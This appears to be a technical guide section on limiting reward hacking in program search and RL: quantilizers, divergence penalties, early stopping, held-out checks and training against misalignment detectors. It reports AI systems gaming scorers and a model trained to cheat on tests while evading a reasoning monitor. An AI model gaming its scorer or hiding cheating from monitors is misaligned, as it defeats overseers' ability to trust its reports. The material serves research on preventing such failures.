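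Suppose 1 in 10,000 candidates games the scorer and thereby outscores every honest program. The gaming programs are then all in the top 1 per cent, where they make up 1 program in 100. A 1 per cent quantilizer picks at random from that top 1 per cent, so it has a 1 per cent chance of returning a gaming program. A search that takes the best of a million candidates almost certainly returns one, because about 100 of those candidates game the scorer. Developers can approximate the quantilizer by drawing 10,000 candidates and picking at random from the 100 with the highest scores.

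Best-of-100 selection also returns a gaming program at most 1 per cent of the time, because it draws only 100 candidates. But with the same limit on risk, the quantilizer gets a higher average score. If scores follow a normal distribution, its choice averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. Taylor proved that no selector with the same limit on every program's probability can beat the quantilizer's average score. The best of a million would average 4.86, so weaker selection gives up a lot of score, though some of it would have been luck.

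*When to use quantilization*, an online post, explains why other cautious selectors lack this guarantee. For example, a search could subtract a penalty from the scores of unusual programs and then return the program with the highest total. It would always return the same program, which may be extremely rare under the base distribution and could contain all the hidden harm.

### Where the bound gives little protection

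The bound is a multiple of the harm already in the base distribution. If half the sorting routines that a language model writes settle ties in Alder's favour, a 1 per cent quantilizer may return such a routine every time. The same can happen if malign hypotheses hold most of the weight in a prior. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions would come from, and warns that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. If 1 program in 10,000 games the score, reducing q from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent raises the upper limit on the chance of selecting one from 1 per cent to 100 per cent.

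The guarantee also assumes that the hidden part of a program's value is never positive. If programs can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as harms, *When to use quantilization* shows that only sampling directly from the base distribution preserves that distribution's average. If hidden harm has a known and tolerable maximum, taking the top-scoring program may be better.

Risk accumulates over repeated choices. An office that adopts 100 programs, each from a separate 1 per cent quantilizer, has up to a 63 per cent chance of adopting at least one that games its scorer. The risk can grow far more if harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a trader sells heavily on one day in ten, and only ten such days in a row would crash the market. The chance of a crash in any ten days is 1 in 10 billion. If heavy selling always scores highest, a 10 per cent quantilizer that chooses separately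 each day will sell heavily every day and cause the crash.

Quantilizing over complete ten-day plans would restore the factor of ten, but good complete plans are harder to find by sampling. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of choices and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming costs are independent.

Evolutionary search has the same problem. If each generation's parents come from the top 10 per cent, an exploit that starts in 1 program in 10,000 can spread to the whole population in four generations, even though each generation on its own stays within the quantilizer's bound.

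### Penalties for leaving the base distribution

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually limit selection with a penalty. The training tries to maximize

average score − β × KL(P ‖ D)

where D is the base model's distribution of outputs, P is the trained model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the exact optimum, P(x) is proportional to D(x) × e^(S(x)/β). As *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) points out, if every score is 0 or 1, no output can be more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base model. Setting β to 0.217 makes this factor 100, the same as for a 1 per cent quantilizer.

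A quantilizer uses only the ranking of scores, whereas this KL penalty allows stronger selection when the gap in scores is larger. With β = 0.217, an exploit that scores 1 gains no advantage over an honest program that also scores 1. If the exploit scores 5, as the best transaction-scheduling exploit did relative to its baseline, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of 100 million. For heavy-tailed scores with no maximum, a KL penalty may give no protection.

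Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is the average of P/D − 1 over the trained program's outputs. KL instead averages the logarithm of P/D. If an output becomes a million times as likely, that logarithm is only about 14, while the ratio used in χ² is a million.

Let r be the correlation between S and V under the base distribution, and measure gains in standard deviations under that distribution. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

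gain in V ≥ (1/r) × [gain in S − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

This is because the score can be written as r times the true value V plus a remainder uncorrelated with V. The remainder's average can shift by at most √χ² of its standard deviations, so any larger gain in score must come partly from V.

A quantilizer's χ² is 1/q − 1, so the theorem also shows how accurate a score must be for a quantilizer to guarantee an improvement. If scores follow a normal distribution, the guarantee requires a correlation above 0.60 when picking from the top half, above 0.81 for the top 10 per cent and above 0.96 for the top 1 per cent. These are worst-case requirements, so a less accurate score may still work. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proves a similar bound and uses a cautious estimate of the true gain as its training objective.

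Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in simulations where they knew the true reward. In the traffic task, the score was average speed, and cars trained without a penalty blocked the slip roads so that highway traffic could move freely. The table shows median true rewards, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
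|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chat answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The last column penalizes changes in how often the program reaches each situation, as well as in what it does there. This matters in insulin dosing, where giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the actions but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For chat answers, the two ways of measuring change are equivalent.

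These results are for the best strength of each type of penalty, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. Developers who cannot measure V would have to choose the strength some other way.

Some methods update the base distribution during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the base model with the current one worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time. But each replacement lets the model move further from the original. With pass-or-fail scores, a limit of a factor of 100 per round allows a factor of a million after three rounds.

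*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that, in searches that revise a language model's instructions, limiting the size of edits is no substitute for limiting changes in behaviour. The same is true of program search. In the cache-eviction search, deleting the five characters `[-k:]` stopped a program from discarding any tokens.

### Softer selection and early stopping

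A search can soften its selection by picking a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that turn images and instructions into actions. With one type of scorer error, the models safely completed 43.8 per cent of tasks without selection and 48.7 per cent when the highest-scoring of 75 candidates was always chosen. Softer selection raised this to 53.0 per cent and reduced safety violations from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. Very soft selection lost most of the gain, and no single setting was best for every type of error.

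Adding random noise to the selection has a similar effect. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that if the scorer's errors are normally distributed, the average error in the winner's score grows without limit under best-of-n as the number of candidates increases, but levels off under a noisy selector. If the noise has the same scale as the errors, this average levels off at one standard deviation of the errors.

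In gradient training, developers can weaken selection by stopping early. *Critical-State RL* (2026) illustrates this with a made-up example in which θ measures how far training has gone:

S = 1 − e^(−θ)

V = S − 0.15θ

The score S always rises with θ, but V peaks at θ = 1.90, where another small step adds as much to the hidden cost as to the score. In the simulation, V reached 0.565 at step 10 and fell to 0.449 by step 60. A rule that stopped when noisy measurements of V no longer improved ended at step 9 on average, with V at 0.560. The same rule applied to S ended later, at step 19, but V was still 0.547, much higher than without stopping.

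*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, V has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. A few independent measurements of V could then locate the peak. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to choose when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model. This produced better answers than a KL penalty did, though the judge was another model, GPT-4.

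Stopping early does not remove an exploit that is present before training starts, as one was in the likelihood-hacking experiment.

### Searching until a check passes

Developers can measure V only with a test, and the search may exploit that test too. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 is bad but scores highly, 1 in 100,000 is good and scores highly, and the rest have low scores. A held-out check passes every good program and 5 per cent of the bad ones. Ten million candidates would include 100,000 high-scoring bad programs, of which 5,000 pass the check, and 100 good programs, which all pass. So 98 per cent of the programs that pass are bad.

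If the office tests one high-scoring program and gives up when it fails, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of using a bad program. If it allows ten attempts, the chance is about 40 per cent, and if it continues until something passes, 98 per cent. Rejecting and retrying is the same as searching with a new score:

S′(p) = S(p) if p passes the check, and −∞ otherwise

The check is now part of the scorer, and a search that raises S′ will find bad programs that the check accepts.

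Several checks can solve the problem if their errors are independent. If each check passes 5 per cent of bad programs, 29 per cent of the programs that pass two checks are good. The figure rises to 89 per cent with three checks and to over 99 per cent with four. If the same bad programs pass all four checks, it stays at 2 per cent, as with a single check.

### Reusing held-out data

Repeated use can also make a check less accurate. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), using data that contained no pattern. The training and held-out sets each had 10,000 examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin flip. An analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was above 63 per cent on both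 sets but 50 per cent on fresh data.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, answers questions about the held-out data without showing the data itself. For each program, it works as follows:

1. It calculates the program's average score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average.
3. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with some random noise and deducts one from a budget B.
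4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If a program has not overfitted, Thresholdout reveals only that its average scores on the training and held-out examples are close. The noise Thresholdout adds limits how much any one held-out example can affect its answers. With n held-out examples, it can accurately answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as fewer than roughly n² programs overfit.

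In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. But the researchers used looser settings than their theorem requires. With the theorem's exact constants, answering 1,000 questions to within 0.05 with a budget of one would require about 7 million held-out examples. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) later derived explicit accuracy bounds for any choice of noise and threshold.

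Like any use of held-out data, Thresholdout does not protect against a flaw in the scorer or a bias on cases missing from the data. Wahi notes that finding a flaw in the judge requires a different judge.

### After a failed check

When a program fails, developers can discard it, restart with a different search, or repair it, and each choice gives the search a different amount of information about the check. Dwork and colleagues count the possible records of this information, which number at most 2ᵇ if the search has received b bits. The union bound for M candidates, which requires ln(M/δ)/ε tests, then applies with M = 2ᵇ. For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, this is 30,000 tests if the search has received no information, plus about 6,900 for every bit. Reporting a single pass rate to three decimal places reveals about 10 bits, which adds 69,000 tests.

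Discarding failed programs reveals the least about the held-out tests. If the only feedback to the search is that each earlier program failed, and the search stops at the first pass, there is only one possible history before each attempt. The same tests can then be used for all k attempts, if there are at least ln(k/δ)/ε of them. Ten attempts need 53,000 tests in total, while drawing a fresh set for each attempt would take ten times as many. This protects against programs that pass by luck, but not against bad programs that the check always accepts.

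Restarting the search with a new prompt, scorer or base distribution can make good programs more common. In the retry example, if 1 in 100 candidates were good instead of 1 in 100,000, 95 per cent of the programs that passed the same check would be good. However, if the developers study the failed tests before redesigning the search, they may tailor the new design to those tests.

Developers usually repair a program by showing the search an input on which the program failed. This can lead the search directly to the fault, and adversarial training relies on it. But if the input is a list of ten bids, their order alone carries 22 bits, which can be enough for the search to add an exception for that one list instead of fixing the fault. After showing the search an input, developers should treat it as training data and test the repaired program on new inputs.

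Wahi describes another check for searches that may have gained access to the answers. Developers include a case whose stored answer is deliberately wrong, so a program that solves the task without reading the stored answer should fail it. If a program passes, they investigate, because it may have done so. A pass can also be a coincidence, so developers should decide beforehand how they will respond.

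### Training against a detector

Gradient training on a check gives the search far more information than a pass-or-fail result on a finished program, because each step moves the network towards passing. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an online post, illustrates the difference with a test for misaligned AI systems. Suppose 10 per cent of training methods produce an aligned system, and the test correctly classifies 90 per cent of systems of either kind. Of 100 systems, nine of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones. If developers discard each system that fails and try another method, the system that eventually passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

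If developers instead train each system to pass, the chance that a passing system is aligned may remain at 10 per cent. The post assumes that every misaligned system that fails is very similar to a misaligned one that passes, so training may only make the fault undetectable. It acknowledges that this is a judgment about how training behaves, not a mathematical result. Discarding systems that fail helps less when few methods work or the test is weak. If only 1 per cent of methods work and aligned systems are just twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, the chance rises only to 2 per cent. One commenter objected that training methods probably succeed or fail together, so trying another one would help less.

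Experiments with language models show that training can defeat a detector. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained a model to pass visible programming tests without alerting a monitor that read its written reasoning. Afterwards, the monitor missed nearly all the model's cheating. Further training restored about half the detections, but the monitor also flagged a substantial share of honest work.

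Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Wahi reports that a revised prompt more than tripled a judge's approval rate by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

Some researchers still see a use for training against detectors. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that developers could use detectors to study how to prevent or remove misalignment, and that this would be more useful if the detectors were more robust. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post on validation, argues that developers should train on some tests and hold out others. The tests they hold out determine how well they can measure alignment and how much retraining will cost.
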